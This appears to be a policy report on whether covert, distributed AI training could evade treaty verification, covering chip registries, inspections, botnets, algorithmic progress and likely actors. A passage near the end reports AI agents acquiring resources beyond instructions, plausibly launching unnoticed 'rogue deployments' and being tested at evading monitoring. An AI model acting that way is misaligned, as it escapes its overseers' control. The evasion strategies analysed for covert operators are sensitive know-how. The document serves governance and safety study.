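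Epoch AI's search for American data centres has similar limits. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

Electricity meters could still help, because training uses a lot of power almost continuously. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Even a low rate would produce many false alarms. If a million buildings had a steady load like that of a hidden site, a test that flagged 95% of the real sites and 1% of the others would find 32 of the 34 sites, but it would also flag 10,000 innocent buildings. Inspectors would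 have to visit about 300 buildings for each real site they found.

### Following the chips

Tracking chips from the factory is easier than searching for them later. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this approach because only a few companies make advanced chips and distributed training lets many data centres work as one. A registry would record each chip's owner and every transfer. Inspectors could start with existing technology by counting chips in known data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave.

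A registry does little about chips that were already missing when it began. MIRI expects governments to locate a very large percentage of existing chips at the start of a treaty. But if they found 99% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 200,000 would remain, roughly 370 times the 544 chips in the 34-node network. They would have to find more than 99.997% to leave fewer than 544. Most of the missing chips would presumably belong to unrelated owners, so the operator would still have to acquire enough of them without being noticed.

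Location verification would make a registry harder to deceive. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the location, usually to a region rather than a building. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

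Ansari expects the software version to be feasible soon and notes that the H100 already has secure hardware that could support it. Rahman is less optimistic about chips already in use, many of which lack the necessary firmware. An operator could combine these older chips with newer, registered ones in the same run. Ansari cites estimates that mechanisms built into new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

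An operator who rents chips leaves records with cloud companies. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network activity, but only when nobody was trying to evade it. Accuracy also falls when a run is split among several providers. Transformer suggests that the government could have providers share information about large customers, which would make split runs easier to recognise.

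### People, money and inspections

Secrecy also depends on everyone who knows about the run keeping quiet. If 50 people know and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within two years is 63%. With five people, it is 10%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 (not including Microsoft staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A covert operator could manage with fewer people by copying published methods, and would need fewer still if AI systems did more of the engineering. Rahman argues that distributed training needs extra staff to install and maintain hardware at many sites. This is a good argument if there are thousands of sites, but a small crew could look after 34.

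MIRI's blog post concludes that a covert run would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of nodes. In Rahman's paper, published a month later, a run needs 34 nodes for 10^25 FLOP and 4,706 for 10^26 FLOP. The argument about technician visits therefore applies only to very large runs.

Rewards could make people more willing to report covert runs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training runs.

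Large purchases leave financial records. Rahman expects investigators in market economies to notice private companies that spend millions to billions of dollars on AI hardware without explanation. That is plausible for the $441 million network that matches Llama 3.1-405B, but a medium-sized company could spend $1.6 million on two nodes without standing out. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplementary measure because a company can forge its accounts, though forgery is riskier if employees can safely report it.

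Short-notice inspections have precedents in arms control. From 2011 to 2022, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear sites 18 times a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no country has ever demanded one. Random inspections would almost never find small clusters. If inspectors visited 18 of the million buildings in the earlier example at random each year, they would have about a 0.06% annual chance of finding one of the 34 sites.

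Inspections are much more useful after a tip, because equipment and records at one site may lead inspectors to others. Rahman advises visiting all suspected sites at the same time, since a run can continue if it loses them one by one.

Rahman rates each measure by how well it would work against private operators and against states:

| Measure | Against non-state operators | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
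|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Rahman judges internet traffic monitoring to be weak because the volumes are small enough to pass for ordinary use. Rahman also rates whistleblowing low against states, because a foreign reward programme can't easily reach people inside a government project. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't vary with the size of the network. I expect all the recommended measures to work less well against two sites than against 4,706.

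### The memory limit

MIRI's draft treaty originally defined a registrable cluster by its computing speed, and counted linked machines as one cluster if more than 25 gigabits per second could flow between them. Hardly any home or office has such a connection, and the drafters assumed that training over slower ones was impractical. Defining clusters by computing speed left a loophole for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Fifty A100s, for example, are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much.

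The revised draft also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. Sixteen H100s have exactly this amount. Rahman estimates that the change reduces the largest model an unregistered node can train from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The operator then has to overtrain a smaller model or split a larger one between nodes.

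MIRI's April 2026 post and Rahman's paper from May both estimate that the limit would force the operator to use five times as many nodes. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being discovered per year, going from 34 sites to 170 would raise the chance of discovery over two years from 7% to 29%. The post claims that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while the paper puts the increase at about 50% for a 10^25 FLOP model. The difference could come from the choice of target or from changes to the simulator. Since the total cost rises by less than the number of nodes, each node would have to be much cheaper, with fewer or older chips.

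However, some networks in Rahman's tables already comply with the limit. These include the two nodes of 16 H100s each that can exceed 10^24 FLOP, and the network of 16 H100 nodes that reaches 10^25 FLOP over 1 Gbps connections. The larger network costs $12.9 million, less than half as much as the 34-node network, and its model is only slightly worse. An operator with good internet connections could therefore avoid most of the extra cost, although the limit would still rule out training a larger model on a single node.

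### Finding a botnet

None of these measures on AI chips would detect a botnet, so defenders would have to rely on owners, antivirus software and police.

The electricity bill would probably not alert many owners. If training adds 150 watts for seven hours a day, a household would use an extra 32 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $5 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Heat and fan noise are more obvious, especially from a laptop that is supposed to be idle. Training also fills most of a graphics card's memory, so games and video software would run badly or fail to start.

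Large downloads are another sign. A computer with a 12 GB card has to download about 9 GB of parameters and optimiser data each time it joins or rejoins the run. If it does so every day, it downloads about 270 GB a month, not counting the results it exchanges with other computers while training.

In a botnet of two million computers, some owners would certainly notice the malware. Even if only 0.1% of them identified and reported it in a year, that would be 2,000 reports. Because the computers all run much the same software, a security company with one sample can update its antivirus program to detect the malware on every computer it protects. The operator can change the software to avoid detection, but would have to keep doing so for months.

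Past botnets often survived for longer than a training run would take. 911 S5, which rented out internet addresses, lasted about eight years, and Sality, which delivered malware, lasted more than two decades. Both are somewhat misleading precedents because these activities put little strain on a computer, unlike training. The mining botnet Smominru is a closer precedent, but most of its machines were probably servers, which have no owner sitting in front of them to notice the fan noise.

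These cases show how long a whole botnet can last. They don't show how long a single infected computer goes unnoticed, which matters more for training. If a typical owner removed the malware after a month, the operator would have to infect the equivalent of the entire botnet about 16 times to sustain a 16-month run.

Police can also target the servers that coordinate the computers, as they have with other botnets. A training run depends on such servers more than cryptocurrency mining does.

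### Whether verification can keep up

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually become confident that nobody is violating rules on large-scale AI. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

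If each of six independent layers had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88% of the time, compared with 66% for three layers. The technical layers mainly monitor chips that the authorities already know about, so only the last three layers might be able to detect a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of those three unclear, and say that the technical layers need substantial research before anyone can rely on them.

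The proposal is also meant for large operations, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips working for several months. The 4,706-node network, with about 75,000 chips, clearly qualifies. The 34-node network has too few chips to count as a large cluster, although in two years it would do as much work as 4,400 of the same chips in three months. The two-node network is far below the intended scale.

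Baker and colleagues accept that the technical layers would fail for very decentralised runs on thousands of consumer devices, but argue that the other three could still work because so many accomplices would be involved. That reasoning applies to volunteers but not to the owners of hijacked computers, who are not accomplices and have nothing to confess, though they would also have no reason to protect the operator.

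Other researchers expect detection to become harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the required facilities shrink, finding hidden hardware is the first part of enforcement to fail, while tracking new chips and monitoring known ones remain feasible for longer. Scher describes clusters of about 8 H100-equivalents as "effectively undetectable", meaning that no known method could reliably find all of them. Rahman's nodes are only twice that size. Scher works at MIRI, which is much more confident in its blog post that a network of such nodes would be caught. The two views are compatible if the network has so many sites that at least one is likely to be found and expose it, but they are hard to reconcile if it has only two.

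Ansari warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. The same paper estimates that governments can require new features in chips only while a few companies make them, and that this period may end between about 2032 and 2036. If work on those features began now and took five and a half to eight years, they would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034, possibly after that period had ended.

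Better algorithms would make a covert run harder to discover. Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years, and at the high end in less than seven months. An operator would then need two hidden sites instead of 34. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being discovered per year, the chance of discovery over a two-year run would fall from 7% to 0.4%. The paper therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now, before they know whether they will need to restrict training.

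The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both doubt that verification can hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. Baker and colleagues see it as a way to oversee the most advanced models while society prepares for their spread. The two sides disagree mainly about how long that can work, which depends on algorithmic progress and on how soon governments begin to track chips.

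### The cost of lower limits

If the memory limit is not enough, Barnett's fallback is to lower the size at which a cluster has to be registered. This would make tracking harder and more intrusive, as *The Closing Window* itself warns.

If the limit fell from 16 H100-equivalents to four, the operator of the 34-node network would need at least 136 sites. The chance of discovery over two years would rise from 7% to 24%, again assuming a 0.1% chance per site per year. But anyone with a standard server of eight H100s, including many university laboratories and small companies, would also have to register it. Inspectors would have far more sites to check, most of them harmless.

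Even the current proposal could affect more people than Rahman expects, because a single modern server can exceed the memory limit of 1,280 GB. Eight of the newer chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks have 1,536 GB in total. Rahman calls the burden of the limit minimal because research workstations and ordinary eight-chip servers fall below it, as H100 servers do with 640 GB.

Monitoring what people do with their chips could also reveal trade secrets and personal data. Ansari adds that governments could abuse central control over computing power, and that countries that import chips will object if a foreign power can locate them or switch them off. Barnett suggests steering small buyers towards cloud services instead of selling them chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. Those buyers would then depend on a cloud company, which would hold records of how much computing each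 used.

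## What the estimates imply for the practical threat

A covert training run makes sense only if the operator ends up with a more useful model than they could download, steal or train openly. In late 2026, hardly anyone is in that position. A treaty that froze lawful development could change this, because the easier routes would stop leading to better models.

### What models can do at each scale

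The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into a single score. The table lists each model's score alongside Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. The compute figures for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and most of the scores could be off by several points.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | about 98 |
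| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | no estimate | 159 |

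No model in the table is very close to 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about four times that much and scored about the same as o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Scores are similar for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max, on either side of 10^25 FLOP, and for GPT-5 and Grok 4, on either side of 10^26. These models write working programs and solve difficult mathematics problems, but the leading models of 2026 are well ahead of them. According to a video by Wiblin (2026), the best models that the research group METR tested early that year completed almost all of its software tasks, even ones that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. Epoch has no compute estimates for most of the newest models, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have likely passed 10^26 FLOP.

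Among the models from 2025 and 2026, compute hardly predicts the score. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Grok 4 with one eighty-sixth of the compute. One reason is that developers now put more effort into training after pre-training. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much pre-training as later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made tripling the later training at least as useful as tripling the pre-training.

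The relevant measure for a covert run is quality-adjusted compute. Rahman's 34-node network achieves 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. An operator with Moonshot's data and skill could therefore, in principle, train a model of about the same ability, though less expert operators would do worse.

The model would also be out of date by the time training finished. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise from GPT-5.5 Pro's 159 to about 168 in December 2026, and to 196 by the end of a 740-day run starting then. A model at Kimi K2.5's level would by then be 48 points behind, twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

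### How fast the required computation falls

A covert operator could aim for a fixed level of capability instead of the frontier. Reaching a fixed level takes less computation every year, though nobody knows how much less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the pre-training computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the factor is 10 a year when post-training is included, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

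The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least computation any model has used to reach each level of ability. That amount falls by a factor of 60 a year on a weighted average over the levels, and by a factor of 16 at the median. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations in small experiments, and its results imply a factor of about 2.2 a year for training runs of 10^23 FLOP.

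The table applies each rate to DeepSeek-V3.2, which took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2025.

| Estimate | Reduction per year | FLOP to match it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Study of 231 language models | 2.7 times | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 × 10^22 |

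The lower estimates cover improvements in pre-training. The higher ones also include better data, later training and learning from the outputs of stronger models, which can greatly reduce the computation needed. DistilBERT, an early model trained on a stronger model's outputs, kept 97% of that model's ability with 3% of the computation. A covert operator could use these methods too, so the higher estimates are more relevant to the threat, but they are less reliable. MIRI's weights are subjective, and Ho warns that trends fitted to a handful of models have occasionally implied progress of 30,000 times a year.

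It seems reasonable to assume that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. In that case, a run near the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty could now produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3.2. AI chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the hardware cost of a given ability would fall by a factor of 4.5 to 15 annually.

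These gains may not apply equally to runs of every size. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replacing an older design with the Transformer, which today's language models use, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the total gains the paper estimates. Both innovations are public, and a covert run of 10^24 FLOP would be large enough to benefit from them. But the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach 10^23 FLOP, so its estimates are weak evidence about even larger runs.

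### Why danger doesn't begin at a threshold

Small models can already do harm. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated that ten V100s, data-centre chips two generations older than the H100, would give criminals enough computing power for a campaign of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning or faked images. The estimate covered models of up to 30 billion parameters and assumed that they are good enough for the job, which isn't proven in every case. However, one of the studies the paper cites found that a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group.

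By the rule of thumb, training a 7-billion-parameter model on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below every legal threshold for general-purpose models and the treaty's threshold for a ban.

Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit strict enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate work. Puri found that ordinary tasks such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation systems each took more computation than any of the campaigns.

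Training thresholds also leave out the computation used to run a model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), leading models did better on all seven benchmarks when they had more computation for each task. Going beyond the usual budgets improved results considerably in advanced mathematics and hacking, but much less in medicine and software engineering. An operator with plenty of chips can therefore make up for some of a mediocre model's weakness by using more computation on each task.

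A model can also pass a threshold without adding any danger. Grok 4 is well past California's threshold, and xAI openly sells access to it. Nous Research's Consilience took 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train and still scored no better than guessing on exam questions. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing technology already allows. By that standard, a covert model that is weaker than a freely available one adds very little risk.

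### Easier ways to get a capable model

The simplest alternative is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones. They are six to seven months behind in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 152 on the ECI. The operator of the 34-node network would spend $31 million and two years training a model that would probably be worse than Kimi K2.6.

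Running the downloaded model takes a few data-centre chips. A consumer graphics card may be enough for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on such cards match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

Further training can make a downloaded model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, or teach it a skill it lacks, and usually takes far less computation than pre-training. A single node of 16 H100s, running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, would reach the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training in six months, so an operator could break this rule without distributing the training.

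An operator who stole a frontier model's parameters would have a frontier model without training one. The files are small compared with the effort of producing them, since the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte. But the thief would have to get past the developer's security. According to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic require two people to approve access to the parameters. Theft is therefore mainly an option for states and insiders.

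An operator could also rent chips and divide the run among many customer accounts. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the 3,050 H100s needed for 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $18 million, not counting any efficiency lost by distributing the work. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could recognise such a run. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, and that these companies identify their customers, record how each job uses the hardware and share reports on large jobs.

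They also assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months, so forcing a run to take three years or more would count as a success. These assumptions suit a run divided into a few large pieces. They are less convincing for pieces of 16 chips, which many smaller firms could host and which might be too small to report. Companies would also need to share reports with each other, which they barely do yet.

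### Reinforcement learning on scattered hardware

Kryś and colleagues expect the training that follows pre-training to suit scattered hardware particularly well. This is mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving a score. One round works as follows:

1. Many machines, each with a copy of the model, write several solutions to each problem.
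2. A program scores the solutions, for example by checking the final answer or running the code.
3. A smaller group of machines adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the better solutions.
4. The other machines download the new version.

Most of the work is in the first step, writing solutions, where the machines don't need to communicate with each other. A solution of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text. In pre-training with a model split across computers, a computer might have to pass on 67 megabytes for every 4,000 tokens, unless it compressed the data. Writing solutions also takes less memory than training, about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. A 12 GB gaming card can therefore run a model of nearly 6 billion parameters but train one of only 0.75 billion.

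Downloading new versions of the model is the slow part. A 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which takes almost an hour and a half to download at 100 Mbps. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines don't have to wait for the download, because they keep writing solutions with a version that is typically two to five steps old.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest decentralised run of this kind that Epoch AI found by the end of 2025. It used more than 800 nodes to continue training QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. The nodes that generated solutions used four times as much computation as the nodes that updated the model, partly because the software discarded any group of solutions that all had the same score, since the model could learn nothing from them.

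The extra training may not have helped INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they note that the cause could be a general problem with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central facility, so that run provides no evidence about training on scattered hardware. INTELLECT-2 shows that the logistics work, but nobody has yet used this method to turn a good model into a much better one over the internet.

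Memory is still a problem for a botnet because the best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Hidden clusters are better suited to the task because a node of 16 H100s has 1,280 GB of memory, enough to run a model with a terabyte of parameters. Adjusting all the parameters would take many times more memory, so the operator would need either a large group of nodes or a method that changes only a small part of the model.

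### Who might try it

**Criminals with a botnet** want money, and training a model is a poor way to make it. Fraud and extortion work with small models that anyone can download. Training would also make infected computers hot and slow, which makes owners suspicious and puts the botnet's ordinary income at risk. For 911 S5, that income was allegedly about $22 million a year. Even if they accepted the risk, the small memory of home graphics cards would limit them, and they would need 5 to 14 months to match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. They are more likely to use hijacked graphics cards to run an existing model, as Guan and colleagues' experimental malware did.

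A non-state group with violent aims might want a model that no company monitors and that does not refuse requests. It could probably afford two nodes for $1.6 million, but it would have more trouble finding people who can manage a large training run. A downloaded model would also be better than anything the group was likely to produce. Small specialised models are a bigger concern. A single 16-H100 node could reach the revoked US threshold for biological models, also 10^23 FLOP, in the same six months, so distributed training makes little difference to that risk.

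**A company avoiding rules** has the money and engineers for distributed training. But in most places it would only avoid having to publish a safety protocol, report incidents and run evaluations, and complying with these rules costs little compared with a frontier training run. Rahman estimates that distributing a 10^25 FLOP run over 100 Mbps connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. The company would also find it hard to sell the model without explaining where it came from. Secrecy would be more attractive if the company wanted to use the model only internally, for example to speed up its own research, or if the law prohibited the run altogether. In either case, the company would need its employees to keep the run secret.

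**A state** has the strongest means, and without a treaty it has no reason to hide from its own laws. Under a treaty, it might train in secret to gain a military advantage or because it feared that a rival was cheating. It wouldn't necessarily need hundreds of tiny sites, because it could put a larger cluster in a military facility closed to foreign inspectors. *The Closing Window* warns that states might stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect and refuse access to sensitive sites afterwards. A state's main constraints are foreign intelligence services and the supply of chips. It would also need first-rate researchers, who are so few that others might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme.

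**An AI system acting without human control** might seek computing power just to finish a task. Developers reward models for completing difficult work, and Wiblin describes a model that ran out of credits for the service it had been told to use and found a free alternative online. Citing METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, *The Closing Window* says future systems might acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. It adds that some systems could do all this and still be too weak to cause large-scale harm. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, divides this ability into parts it can test separately, including a model's ability to obtain its own parameters and to acquire money or computing power.

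The best evidence comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents in use there could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which AI systems operate without any human knowing, and that they plausibly had a reason to. At Anthropic, METR's tester found gaps through which a model might run roughly one copy of itself unnoticed. If a model took many harmful actions, he expected the company to catch it within days, or at most weeks.

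The models were much worse at staying hidden. According to Wiblin, they scored close to chance at distinguishing effective strategies for evading monitoring from ineffective ones. In a separate test, a model with $5,000 and four days of internet access earned nothing in any of four attempts.

A covert pre-training run would require months of secrecy and hundreds of data-centre chips, far more than these models could manage. A rogue system would also have little need for such a run, since copying itself or training itself further would be easier than building a new model from scratch. But these results are from spring 2026, and long-term planning is one of the abilities companies are trying hardest to improve.

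### Disagreements about policy

Rahman considers the enforcement gap real and growing. He argues that the extra cost of distributed training deters developers today, but that they might pay it if regulation became a serious obstacle. His argument is convincing for fixed thresholds, because better algorithms and cheaper chips steadily reduce the cost of secretly training a model with a given level of capability.

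Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power, rather than slow connections, to keep decentralised projects behind the frontier. But it accepts that such projects limit what regulation can achieve, because rules that rely on large data centres can't cover models small enough to train without one. Its view is compatible with Rahman's, since a network far too small to compete with OpenAI can still be large enough to break a 10^24 FLOP ban.

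Transformer reported in 2025 that decentralised training had not yet undermined policy. It cited the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who considered the fears overstated because only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power for frontier models, even across several sites. This is still a good argument about the frontier, but a weak one about training at 10^25 FLOP, since Rahman's network for that target has only 544 chips. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning could make decentralisation easier, though Epoch AI's Ege Erdil said this kind of training was still poorly understood.

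Dean Ball is the most sceptical about thresholds. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the autumn of 2024, he argues that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers small firms that nobody meant to regulate. Raising it would exempt small models that are as capable as last year's large ones. He adds that people can use a threshold for checking cloud customers to work out how small to make each piece of a run. Ball thinks a network of millions of home computers is unlikely. He would rather prepare society for widely available AI than try to control who develops it, and he compares strict control to the war on drugs.

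The evidence since then supports Ball's point about small models. Thresholds still identify the few companies that train the largest models, which is the purpose of most current laws, but they are much less useful for preventing anyone from obtaining a model with a given ability.

### If a treaty removes the legal alternatives

Under the restrictions that *The Closing Window* describes, people could continue to download and use existing models, but nobody could lawfully train much better ones. Large clusters would be supervised, which would make it much harder to rent chips for a secret training run.

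A covert training run would keep its value for longer if lawful development stopped. At today's pace of development, a two-year run would fall 28 ECI points further behind the frontier before it finished. After a stop, it would not fall any further behind, and a modest lead could last for years. States and well-funded companies would have the most to gain, while criminals could still use the models they already had.

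Training from scratch would still be an inefficient way to get ahead, because a run on Rahman's 34 nodes would mostly reproduce the quality of open-weight models that existed before the treaty.

The operator would do better to download a model and continue training it, especially with reinforcement learning. In 740 days, the 34 nodes could perform up to 2.8 × 10^25 operations, 280 times the treaty's limit for further training. Nobody has tested how much this would improve a model, and INTELLECT-2 is a reason for caution about expecting large gains. Still, further training is probably the most serious form of illicit distributed training under a treaty, because it avoids much of the communication that makes distributed pre-training inefficient.

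Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for developers with little computing power to catch up: finding better methods and data on their own, copying innovations from the leading companies, and training on the outputs of stronger models. A treaty would leave few new innovations to copy and no new stronger models to learn from. If much past algorithmic progress came from larger training runs, a limit on their size would also slow future progress. Rahman's assumption of 50% a year may then be too high, but an operator with good researchers could still make some progress alone.

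A ban on open-weight releases, or a decision by developers to stop publishing them, would have a similar but weaker effect. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised training would then matter more as another source of unrestricted models. But closed models would continue to improve, so theft would also become more attractive.

All of this assumes that governments act before anyone publishes or steals a model capable of catastrophic harm. After that, limits on training would come too late for that model, since a few chips could run it.
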